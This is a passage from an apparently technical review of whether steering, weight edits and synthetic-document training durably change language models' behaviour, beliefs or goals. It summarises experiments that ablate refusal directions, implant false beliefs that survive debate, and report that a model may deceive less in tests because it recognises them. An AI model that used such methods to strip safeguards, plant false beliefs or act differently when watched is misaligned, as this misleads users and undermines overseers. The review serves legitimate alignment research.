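A model can also continue an edited behaviour after the edit has ended. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that were more active when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer. They then boosted one or a few of these latents, only at the first step of the answer, while the prompt asked for a direct answer with no explanation.

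Slight steering at the first step raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, not far below the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason. The same steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 46.7% to 88.8%. Both models reasoned even though the prompt still told them to give no explanation.

The first word of the answer probably accounts for much of steering's effect. In an example with the smaller Llama model, steering changed the most likely first token from a dollar sign or a number to "Let", which often opens a worked solution. The model then had the start of an explanation to continue. This fits the idea that steered text becomes context that supports the edit.

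When He and colleagues delayed the push on a single latent, its effect dropped sharply after the first step and soon approached zero. Some direct answers are only about three tokens long, so a slightly later push may come after the answer is written. The latent's own activity also peaked early and died away, even when the model was prompted to reason. The effect therefore seems to persist without the latent staying active.

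We still can't be sure that the text carries the effect, because the cache also holds the altered state from the first step. Starting an unsteered answer with the word "Let" would help separate these two explanations. The same question remains open for Zhu and Zhu's one-time edits.

Most of the steered answers were short, with Llama-3.3-70B averaging only 53 tokens. But steering lengthened the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, from 105 to 3,742 tokens on a set of graduate-level science questions. One push can apparently start a very long answer if the model already tends to write long ones. This result is therefore a poor guide to edits that work against a model's baseline bias.

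The effect of steering didn't always last. On questions that depended more on recalling facts, some steered models remarked that step-by-step reasoning was unnecessary and answered directly, as the prompt had asked. They reverted on their own, but this doesn't count as resistance because the steering had already ended.

He and colleagues also ran the opposite edit, continuously suppressing 25 reasoning latents in Qwen3-4B while the prompt asked it to think step by step. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average answer grew from 421 tokens to 479. The model mostly didn't recover, despite having plenty of tokens in which to do so. This shows that writing more steps doesn't necessarily undo an edit, but it isn't clean evidence that an edit survives reasoning, because suppressing 25 latents at once may have damaged the model's general ability.

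### Steps that a model writes but doesn't use

Reasoning can expose an edit only if the model writes a correct check and then acts on it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* that models often write such a check without acting on it.

They measured how much a step matters by slightly changing the numbers in it and asking the model for its answer straight afterwards. Write Δ for the probability of the model's original answer with the step intact, minus the probability with the step changed. They calculated Δ once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed as well. The score for the step is

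½(|Δ with earlier steps intact| + |Δ with earlier steps changed|)

A score of 0.005 or less means that changing the step moves the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open-weight model, scored this low, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Some of these steps were checks of earlier work.

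Zhao and colleagues then made a steering vector from the difference between steps with high and low scores. Adding it to a step should make the model rely on that step more, and subtracting it should make the model rely on it less. They tested both on steps with planted errors. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adding the vector misled the model in 55.0% of the cases where it had previously ignored the error on one set of competition problems, compared with 4.0% for a random vector. Subtracting it made the model overcome the error in 55.7% of the cases where the error had misled it, compared with 26.9% for a random vector.

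These figures are for whichever layer worked best, so they somewhat overstate the effect. The random vector's 26.9% also shows that almost any disturbance can sometimes make a model ignore a step. Making it use a step is harder, and the evidence that steering can do this is stronger. Adding the vector also increased attention to the step by an average of 193%.

The most relevant test used cases where the model had written a correct check but hadn't used it, and answered wrongly because of earlier errors. Steering the check so that the model relied on it fixed up to 51% of these answers.

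An edited model could therefore write "this has nothing to do with the question" and still give an answer that follows the edit. A researcher who reads its reasoning would count that remark as resistance. The answer could also revert without the reasoning ever mentioning a problem. Tests of long reasoning need to score the final answer separately from the text before it.

None of these studies steered a value or a goal while varying the length of the reasoning. The closest evidence comes from steering models toward topics, and it may not apply to values or goals. If a model answers a question about fractions by discussing Roman aqueducts, it can find the mistake by rereading the question. But if a user asks whether to leave a stable job and the edit makes the model favour security, rereading the question won't reveal a mistake, because both answers are reasonable. With longer reasoning, the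 model may then only add more arguments for staying. An edited goal that conflicts with the user's explicit instructions would be easier to detect, since the model could check its answer against the prompt.

### Are larger models harder to steer?

Some evidence suggests that larger models resist steering more. McKenzie and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Activation Steering with Llama 2 Models and Refusal Mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which found that CAA was less effective in larger models. In their own experiments, McKenzie and colleagues found substantial self-correction only in the largest model, and the self-monitoring prompt had larger effects in larger models.

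Those models differed in more than size. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B about 41% of the way through its layers, and the four smaller models between 48% and 62%. They chose the earlier layer partly because it gave clearer cases of recovery. Steering earlier leaves the model more layers in which to correct the disturbance, so the choice of layer may explain some of the gap. The models also came from two families with different training.

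*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* forecasts from this pattern that steering could stop working if better models recover from stronger steering. Steering that is too weak lets the model recover, and steering that is too strong makes it incoherent, so the usable range between the two could shrink to nothing. The post compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people can usually ignore, and strong steering to a delusion, which makes them less capable in general.

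It backs this up with a small experiment on Gemma 3 models. The steering vector was the difference between activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. The experiment tested whether steering could make a model call the caracara an owl before the model started failing five simple programming questions. Smaller models gave the wrong answer fairly easily. The largest ones became incoherent first, so no steering strength worked. Two more questions, tested on three of the smaller models, showed the same trend.

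This was a very crude form of steering, with a vector built from one pair of words. Commenters on the post suggest that larger models may need better vectors or steering at more layers. One of them, who steers through the weights, reports no clear limit in Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. The post's author thinks false facts may be unusually hard to instil because larger models store facts more redundantly, but also argues that a safety method is fragile if it works only as long as researchers keep finding better ways to steer.

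The experiment also measured whether the edit took hold at all, not just whether it lasted. In the largest models, it never took hold at any strength, so there was nothing to revert. A model that is hard to edit can still keep an edit once it has one.

Other results count against a general rule. Vitenko's vector, translated into the activations of larger Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters, shortened their reasoning by 30–35%. The strength needed didn't rise steadily with size. It was 1.0 for the 1.7B model, 0.75 for the 8B and 30B models, and 1.5 for the largest. On competition problems, raising the strength to 2.0 made the largest model hit its token limit 39% of the time, which suggests that its usable range was fairly narrow. The single push used by He et al. worked well on Llama-3.3-70B, the model that showed the most self-correction. In the conversations about security studied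 by Liscio et al., the 70B Llama model stayed far more coherent under CAA than the 8B one.

Whether a steered model corrects itself seems to depend on whether the edit pushes it toward something it already does. Steering produced two ordinary behaviours, reasoning step by step and carrying on with a solution, at every model size tested. By contrast, talking about body positions in a probability lesson or calling a falcon an owl conflicts with the question or with what the model has learned. Larger models may be better at detecting that conflict without being harder to steer in general.

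The prediction that this will happen soon rests on an analogy with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. According to the post, the first signs of it appeared in Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. By February 2026, the testing organisation Apollo couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 rarely deceived in its tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Resistance to steering might grow as quickly, but the growth of evaluation awareness doesn't establish that it will. Llama-3.3-70B came out in December 2024, so repeating McKenzie and colleagues' 38 questions on newer models would test the forecast more directly than the owl experiment does.

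## Do edits written into the weights hold better?

Some edits written into the weights do hold better. After training on tens of thousands of invented documents, Llama-3.3-70B retained plausible false beliefs through four turns of debate. Small edits to a single stored fact are less reliable and often fail when the prompt mentions the old answer. Further training can also bring back a behaviour that an edit removed, even though the edit is still in the weights.

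None of the edits in this section changed a goal in the strict sense. Most targeted facts, and the rest targeted refusal and brevity.

### What moving the edit changes

Although a weight edit needs no intervention while the model runs, it can compute exactly what steering computes. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed a direction d, of length one, from everything the network writes to the residual stream. If part of a layer turns an internal vector z into the output Wz, then

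Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z = W′z

A model with the matrices W′ gives the same answers as the unedited model does when researchers remove d from each of those outputs at run time. A user's arguments should therefore work equally well against both. The fixed vector that CAA adds can't be written into a matrix this way because it doesn't depend on z.

An edit in the weights can also depend on the text. When its cue appeared only once, *DIAL*'s weight adapter had lost almost all its effect by the tenth turn.

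The old behaviour may also survive elsewhere in the network. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) explains that each step of a layer outputs h + F(h), where h is the activation that enters it. Changing the step's weights changes F but leaves the added h as it was, whereas steering the output shifts the whole sum. So a weight edit in one layer doesn't remove what earlier layers have contributed, and later layers may still produce the old answer in their own way.

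### Changing one stored fact

Localized factual editing treats a matrix in the network's MLP as a lookup table. The input k is the activation at the last token of the subject, such as "France", and the output v = Wk helps the model produce what it knows about the subject, such as "Paris". To make the matrix return a new output v*, the simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ/‖k‖²

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For another input k′ of the same length, the result is

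W′k′ = Wk′ + cos(k, k′) × (v* − Wk)

so the correction arrives in proportion to how similar the new input is to the original one. The activation at "France" also carries information about the text before it. If an opening paragraph changes that activation until its cosine similarity to k is 0.6, only 60% of the correction gets through. Practical methods use more careful updates, so their exact losses differ. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts the update to directions that should leave other facts alone.

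Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested how easily such edits fail. In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president does so when completing a plain sentence, but names Biden again if the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president. They call this *superficial editing*.

They put one of three kinds of text in front of the original prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question containing it. The table shows how often edited versions of Llama-3-8B then gave the old answer. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still preferred the correct answer, measured on the Wikipedia set.

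| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question | Similar subjects unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% | 52% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% | 48% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% | 85% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% | 86% |
| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% | 90% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% | 89% |

Without the added text, the edits succeeded in 95–100% of cases on the usual measure. In the Wikipedia test, the two methods whose edits reverted least also did the most damage to other facts. This suggests a trade-off between making an edit precise and making it last, although the pattern is less consistent in the other models and the other kinds of text.

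Xie and colleagues built the test set from prompts that had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND revert, so these percentages don't estimate how often an edit fails in ordinary use. AlphaEdit and PMET weren't used to select the prompts, but models edited with them still reverted more often than the others when the added text was a summary or a repetition, so the weakness isn't limited to the methods used in the selection. It also persisted in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, which reverted in 73% of cases when edited with AlphaEdit and given the Wikipedia text.

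### Where the old answer comes from

Xie and colleagues traced the failures to two places. In the earlier layers, the added text makes the new answer build up more slowly at the subject's last token, as we would expect from the lookup calculation. The old answer overtakes the new one only in later layers, where certain attention heads bring it to the end of the prompt.

The researchers set these heads' outputs to zero to check that they matter. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, so the heads explain only part of the reversion.

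It is also unclear how much of this effect comes from memory. All three kinds of added text contain the old answer, and a model can repeat a name because it has just read it. An attention head that copies names from the prompt would look much like one that retrieves a stored fact. Running the same test with a wrong name that the model never associated with the subject would show how much of the effect is copying.

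A second experiment makes it less likely that copying is the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues trained a small Llama model to forget facts about 50 subjects, one subject at a time, then searched for strings of text that made it answer anyway. The strings didn't have to include the answer. They found 50 usable cases, covering 26 of the subjects. Certain later attention heads again carried the old information, and removing the most relevant tenth of the components in those heads' output matrices cut the probability of the old answer from 54% to 29%. The sample was small, but the result fits the idea that training had blocked one route to the facts and left others open.

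### Teaching a belief through documents

Another way to change a model's belief is to train it on documents that treat the new belief as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this synthetic document fine-tuning. They begin with several paragraphs describing the false fact, its background and its consequences. A language model then writes and revises news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents consistent with this description. The researchers train low-rank adapters on 40,000 of these documents (about 20 million tokens), mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

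Training on varied documents worked about as well as training on paraphrases of the original account when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but much better when the model had to use the fact in reasoning about something else. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F could apply this when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama-3.3-70B. They grouped them by plausibility:

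- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS
- false versions of recent events that the training data does cover
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

They compared the documents with AlphaEdit and with a persuasive system prompt, which they picked as the best of 20 written by another model.

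### Debate, self-scrutiny and contrary evidence

In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, the model had to find the errors in a passage that supported the implanted fact. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the belief for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

The document-trained models mostly kept their beliefs in all three tests, except when the belief was obviously false. In the debates they often tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented documents. The prompted models used the false fact readily in ordinary tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout.

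In the 2022 Kansas abortion referendum, for example, voters rejected the amendment, but the implanted account had it passing by 52% to 48%. Even with a warning in the system prompt that the models had learned something false, the document-trained model still gave the false result. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit both answered that the amendment had failed.

AlphaEdit's result is weaker evidence about persistence than it looks, because a belief that never took hold can't revert under pressure. The method changes one association at a time, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each account into many single-sentence edits. It often changed one aspect of an account without making the rest consistent, and using more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. Xie and colleagues' simpler facts are a fairer test of localized editing because those edits worked before the pressure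 began.

Edits that implanted obvious errors failed. The model trained on inverse cube gravity, for example, used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a passage about it. Direct questions alone would have made this edit look secure. The probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer predicted an implant's success fairly well, accounting for around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

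The implanted belief could also survive a conflict with the model's other aims. Slocum and colleagues set up situations where the false answer would cause real harm. A model that was only told to pretend the fact was true often stopped pretending. The document-trained model was much more likely to stick to the subtle errors and the false recent events.

Documents weakened the implanted beliefs more than arguments did. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts, belief in the false ones fell substantially. A search result supporting the false account moved the unedited model by a comparable amount for most kinds of fact, so the implanted belief was about as open to authoritative evidence as a real one. That may be reassuring about the quality of the edit, but it also means that an agent with web access could come across evidence that undoes it.

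Looking inside the model only partly showed which beliefs would last. Classifiers trained to distinguish true from false statements labelled most implanted facts as true, apart from the most obvious errors, in both the document-trained and the prompted models, even though the prompted ones gave way much more easily. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter classifiers on a smaller model, using other implanted facts as examples. Among the facts implanted through documents, these classifiers labelled the obvious and subtle errors as false, but they missed all the events after the training data ends and three of the five false recent events. The most fragile beliefs therefore looked different from real knowledge, but so did subtle errors of the kind that mostly survived debate in the larger model.

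### Longer reasoning

For the reasoning tests, Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, two of them obvious errors. They told the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. They also varied how long it thought, in one case by asking it to imagine spending anything from five seconds to a full working day on the question.

More thinking made little difference. The model switched between the implanted belief and the truth during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, counting both directions. When it switched, it usually moved to the truth on the obvious errors and to the implanted belief on the more plausible facts, so extra reasoning sometimes helped the edit.

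The longest reasoning was about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mostly repeated itself. If 10% of the remaining beliefs reverted in every stretch of that length, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) would remain after 12,000 tokens. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the model tended to settle on an answer early and stay with it. But a model trained to question its own assumptions might not settle so quickly. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their assumptions.

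Belief in the implanted false facts stayed level or rose with model size across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. This is the opposite of the owl experiment's result for crude steering. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from the same documents, which would strengthen an edit made by training but not a vector added from outside.

### Can further training undo the edit?

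An argument in a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the edit is intact in the next conversation. Further training changes the weights for every later conversation, and it can weaken the edit even if no one intends it to.

Glass and colleagues studied this with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit removed or weakened the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. Another amplified a direction associated with short answers:

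W′ = W + a(ddᵀW)

Here a sets how much the edit amplifies the component of Wz along d. The edit can only strengthen an existing tendency, because it has no effect when that component is zero.

They then trained all the weights in one of two ordinary ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, about 0.1% of which they estimate were refusals. The second was reinforcement learning, in which another model scored the answers and gave low marks to harmful ones.

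The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests before and after the supervised fine-tuning. Retention compares the edited model with an unedited one that had the same training, as defined at the start of this report.

| Model | Unedited | Edited | Unedited, then trained | Edited, then trained | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 99% | 63% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 99% | 51% | 0.51 |
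| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 96% | 45% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 98% | 86% | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 79% | 62% | 0.30 |

Average retention is 0.38. Glass and colleagues get 0.31 because they use the original model as the baseline throughout. The choice of baseline matters most for SOLAR. After the same training, the edited SOLAR still refused less often than the unedited one, which the training had made refuse more often. Measured against the original model, SOLAR seems to have lost the whole edit.

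After reinforcement learning, the edited models refused only 7% of harmful requests on average, almost the same as before. The brevity edit also lasted, though a little less well than the raw lengths suggest, because the training shortened the unedited models' answers too. Adjusting for this lowers the average retention from 1.03 to about 0.86. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning weakens the edits less.

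Glass and colleagues propose that an edit fades when the training data opposes it. This fits the refusal results, since the supervised data contained refusals. It fits the brevity results less well. The same data included little that directly rewarded long answers, and the brevity edit lasted well in the three Llama models, but SOLAR's answers returned to their original length. They didn't vary the share of opposing examples, which would be the natural test of this explanation.

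Most surprisingly, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of the 20 runs, even where most of the behaviour returned. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so the direction of the change is more telling than this small percentage. Along the edited direction, the training update had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071 to the pattern that was there before the edit. If training had been restoring what the edit removed, the similarity should have been much closer to 1.

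The models apparently learned to refuse through another mechanism. Glass and colleagues didn't identify it or check whether removing the same direction again would stop the refusals. Still, the result means that an edit can be intact in the weights and no longer work, so the behaviour has to be tested again after training. With steering at run time, researchers could at least compute a new vector for the retrained model.

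### From facts to goals

The document experiments give some reason to expect that an implanted goal could last. The false beliefs affected tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, so the model was doing more than repeating a sentence. A goal may be harder to argue away than a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 challenged the false beliefs by pointing out contradictions with other things the model knew, but no fact directly contradicts a preference for security over independence.

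However, a new goal has to compete with preferences the model already learned in training. If it strongly opposes one of them, it may hold less well, as the implanted belief in inverse cube gravity did compared with the one about the Kansas referendum. Refusal can return after fine-tuning, which shows how easily a well-established behaviour can recover, although there the pressure came from training and not from argument.

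A fact also affects action through goals that the model already has. A model whose goal is to give a correct recipe will write 450°F if it believes that this is the right temperature, without any change in its goal. This may help explain a result in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, which trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions but not what the models did in later tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a later task that measured gender bias. Training on examples of a preference may therefore edit a goal better than training on documents that give reasons for it.

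Even that could produce something shallower than a goal. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a false account was true. Once those instructions were removed, the model no longer expressed the belief. A model trained to act out a goal might similarly learn a role that it drops in another setting. Slocum and colleagues list beliefs about what ought to be the case as an open question.

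So the results on facts probably carry over best to mild changes in values, such as giving more weight to security in career advice, where the unedited model already treats both sides as reasonable. They are much weaker evidence about a goal that the model was trained to reject.

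## Does persistence show that the goal itself has changed?

Persistence alone doesn't show that the goal itself has changed. An edit can hold because the researcher keeps applying it strongly, while the computation behind the old behaviour is still there. An edit can also fail to hold even though it did change what the model computes from, because unedited models also change their answers when users argue with them or show them evidence. Whether the goal has changed depends on the edit's depth, which is the extent to which later computation uses the edited value.

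The evidence on depth comes from edits to a stored state in a puzzle, simple word tasks, refusal, and the language of a reply. None of these is strictly a goal.

### Why holding is not enough

The argument that persistence shows a deeper change is roughly that if an edit only covered up the old behaviour, pressure would bring that behaviour back. Pressure didn't, so the edit did more than cover it up.

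An edit can persist without changing the goal itself. In the additive formula for steering and context, an edit shifts the log-odds by the same amount however much opposing text is in the context, but it leaves the model's prior leaning unchanged. The old behaviour can return as soon as the researcher sets the steering strength to zero.

Surviving a test is good evidence that an edit is deep only if shallow edits usually fail the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of deep edits survive ten turns of argument, and so do 80% of edits that are shallow but strong. If an edit was equally likely to be either kind before the test, its survival raises the probability that it is deep from 50% to only 53%.

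Persistence doesn't show that the goal has changed even when the edit is made in the weights, because a weight edit can perform exactly the same computation as steering. Such an edit lasts without anyone reapplying it, but that doesn't make it a deeper change.

### Why giving way doesn't settle it either

A user could push Liscio and colleagues' unsteered models from universalism to power, and a search result could shift an unedited model's beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' tests. The unedited models presumably still had their original leanings and beliefs before these shifts.

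We can judge an edited preference more fairly by comparing it with a natural preference of equal strength. Suppose an edited model recommends the safer option in 80% of dilemmas. We can find another kind of choice in which the unedited model takes one side 80% of the time, then argue equally hard against both preferences. If the natural preference falls to 60% and the edited one to 58%, the edit is about as robust as something the model learned in training. If the edited preference falls to 25%, it is much less robust.

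If an edited preference stays at 80% whatever the user says, and so holds much better than a natural preference would, the edit may also be shallow. Someone who values security would usually worry less about the user leaving a job after learning that the user has ten years of savings. A vector that adds the same push toward security regardless makes the savings less likely to change the model's answer.

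### A state that the model computes from

To show that an edit is deep, a researcher needs to know what the model should do next if it uses the edited value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task where this is known exactly. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write the state after each move.

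Each state has two parts. One depends only on which moves have occurred, so the model can read it off the list. The other is a hidden bit that also depends on their order. The moves follow the multiplication rules of either the quaternion group or the dihedral group (the rotations and reflections of a square).

The quaternion group makes a convenient example. We can write its eight elements as ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, with the letter as the visible part and the sign as the hidden bit. Order matters because i × j = k, while j × i = −k. (The model saw arbitrary letters instead of these symbols.)

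Suppose the model has correctly written that the current state is +k, and the next move is i. Since i × k = −j, the next sign should be minus. The researchers then edit the activation at the sign token so that it represents −k, while the printed text still shows +k. If the model computes from the edited value, it should get i × (−k) = +j and write a plus.

The edit added a vector to the model's activations once, at layer 12 of 28. This vector was the part of the difference between the average activation in the desired state and the average in the current state that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace. The next sign then followed the edited state in 80% of test cases in the quaternion group and 91% in the dihedral group. Edits of the same rank in random directions had this effect in about 2% of cases.

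This result could still come from an edit that just makes the model write "plus". The *move-swap control* tests for that by keeping the edited state and changing the next move. In the example, if the move is j instead of i, the answer becomes j × (−k) = −i, so the model should write a minus, and an edit that always favoured "plus" would fail the test. The model's answers matched the actual move more often than the alternative by 57 percentage points in the quaternion group and 68 in the dihedral group.

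Shih and colleagues also tested whether the edit transferred a continuation along with the state. They copied in an activation from another sequence that had reached the desired state but then continued with a different sign. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, and the other sequence's continuation in the rest. The main result also held in Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state was 93% and 94%.

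These tests don't rule out the possibility that the edit just made the model reverse its next answer, because in both groups reversing the sign of a state always reverses the sign of the next state, whatever the move. This seems unlikely, because the edit was at the token that records the state, and in the quaternion group 94% of its selective effect passed through one attention connection from that token to the position where the model predicts the next sign. Still, editing the letter as well as the sign would be a stricter test.

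The edit depended on how the model was trained. In a second copy, trained on the same moves and final answers but never to write the intermediate states, the edit did no better than chance. Writing the states during training apparently gave the model a variable that it read and updated, which Shih and colleagues call a *register*. A researcher can't edit a goal this way unless the model has a comparable variable for its goal.

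### How long the edited state lasted

In the main test, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. They also let the Qwen model write its own states and kept only the runs with no errors up to that point, which were 46% of runs in the quaternion group and 77% in the dihedral group.

| What followed the edited state | Quaternion | Dihedral |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | 66% | 90% |
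| Second state after the edit | 73% | 86% |
| Third | 70% | 86% |
| Fourth | 70% | 85% |
| Final answer | 72% | 85% |

The percentages for the second to fourth states come from published differences between following the edited path and following the original one. The quaternion result fell just short of the 70% the researchers had required in advance for the next state.

The edit had ended by then, so the effect persisted without it. But the later rows are weaker evidence of depth than the first, because once the model has written the next state, the edited path is in the text. A model that reads its last written state and applies the next move will stay on that path even if nothing remains of the internal edit. The move-swap control, which covers a single step, is better evidence of depth than the whole run of later states.

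A register also plays a different role from a goal. The model kept applying the same rules, but its record of its current state was wrong. Similarly, the maze network of Mini and colleagues may have kept heading for the cheese while representing it in the wrong place. To show that a goal had changed, researchers would need to find that the edited value determines which outcome the model works towards.

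### When steering works without restoring a state

Shih and colleagues then tested *function vectors*, a widely used kind of steering, in the same way. A function vector is an average of the outputs of a few attention heads, recorded while a model reads examples of a task. Adding it can make the model perform the task without good examples.

The first test, in the quaternion puzzle, used a vector that produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases, fairly close to the 80% for the register edit. But only 6–13% of the vector's squared length lay in the register's subspace. Two edits can therefore affect behaviour similarly while being quite different inside the model, although later layers might still convert one into the other.

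In the next experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English into Spanish. A correct prompt had ten examples, such as dog → perro and cat → gato. A shuffled prompt had the same words but matched the answers to the wrong words. The researchers then tried to restore the right behaviour on the shuffled prompt by editing the activation at its last token.

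If the function vector restores the state the model is normally in when it does the task, then copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the same layer should work. So should a function vector scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts.

Neither did. The table shows how far each edit shifted the log-probabilities towards the right answer, as a share of the shift produced by copying in the correct activations at that layer and every later one. The scores are averages over 64 new prompts per model.

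| Edit at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations, this layer and all later ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct activation, this layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

At their usual strengths, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Length alone doesn't explain their effect, since a random vector of the same length did much worse. Only the vector for the correct task clearly helped in Llama, but a vector for another task worked at least as well in Qwen, so calling the original a "past-tense vector" there overstates how specific it is.

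The researchers also tested whether the vectors favoured the correct answer or just particular words. They let the prompt decide which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer, then swapped the labels. If the edit had made the model try to answer correctly, its effect should have moved to the other label after the swap. This didn't happen in either model, and part of the effect stayed attached to the same label. We'd expect this sort of failure from an edit that changes an output without changing what the model is trying to achieve.

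### What subtracting the vector tests

Steering might still start something that later layers carry on by themselves. To test this, Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again further up. Write h for the unedited activation at the later layer, v for the vector, and Δ for everything the layers in between did differently because of v. Then

before subtraction: h + v + Δ

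after subtraction: h + Δ

If the layers have converted the push into a task state of their own, Δ should be enough to keep the new behaviour going.

The researchers repeated the test in Qwen and Llama, using seven vectors in each model, drawn from four word tasks. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22–24 of 28 in Qwen and 18–25 of 32 in Llama. Even when the effect survived, it doesn't clearly show a task state, because comparison vectors also affected the answer by those layers.

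So the edit kept depending on the original push, but that doesn't make it shallow. A stored value can sit unchanged until a later layer uses it, and an edit that works this way would fail the subtraction test. The register edit, for example, enters at layer 12, and in the quaternion group the model mostly reads it at layer 22. If someone subtracted it at layer 15, the edit would probably fail too, because the value would be gone before the model used it. Shih and colleagues report no such test of the register.

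Subtraction can also overshoot. If the layers in between have already removed 30% of v, subtracting all of v leaves −0.3v. In Qwen, that is a push in the opposite direction about 23 times as large as the natural difference. It would be cleaner to measure how much of v remains and subtract only that.

The comparison of sizes has a similar problem. The attention heads that supply the function vectors appear to be in layers 16–18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the researchers added the vectors at layers 7 and 8. At those earlier layers, the last token may not yet carry much information about the task. If so, the natural difference would be small, and copying in the token's activation would do little. The later heads would still attend to the shuffled examples, because the edit did not change the earlier tokens. The task state could exist at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

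The test also covered one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there, so 77 and 26 may not be typical. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, a CAA vector at a strength of +1 was roughly as large as the average natural difference. It noticeably increased corrigible answers, though it acted on every token of the reply.

### What an unusually large push can do

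A large push doesn't have to be misleading. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common ways of editing activations all moved them away from their natural range. Sometimes this is harmless. If the next computation multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, any extra change δ with Wδ = 0 makes no difference, because

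W(h + δ) = Wh

Other changes can activate pathways that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues constructed small examples in which activating these pathways produced exactly the behaviour a researcher would expect, but not through the model's usual mechanism. Activating them can also cause a *dormant* change in behaviour, which appears only in situations the researcher hasn't tested. A model that keeps favouring security under a very large push could be using a pathway unrelated to how it normally weighs risks, and could behave oddly in other kinds of conversation.

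Steering towards refusal seems more orderly than that. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added refusal vectors at every token in three small models and traced which internal connections carried the effect. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of it. In two of the models, they compared vectors from three methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions but worked through largely the same connections. Random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect in the same kind of test.

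Steering that works through a specific part of the network probably does more than damage the network in general. But Cheng and colleagues compared steered with unsteered runs, so their result doesn't establish that the model uses the same connections when it refuses a harmful request without steering.

They also froze the attention scores, so that steering couldn't change which earlier tokens the model attended to. This lowered performance by only 8.83%, so refusal vectors apparently work mainly by changing the information that attention carries forward. Steered values building up in the cache could therefore matter a good deal in a long conversation, even if the model never attends more to its own replies.

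### How later layers can undo an edit silently

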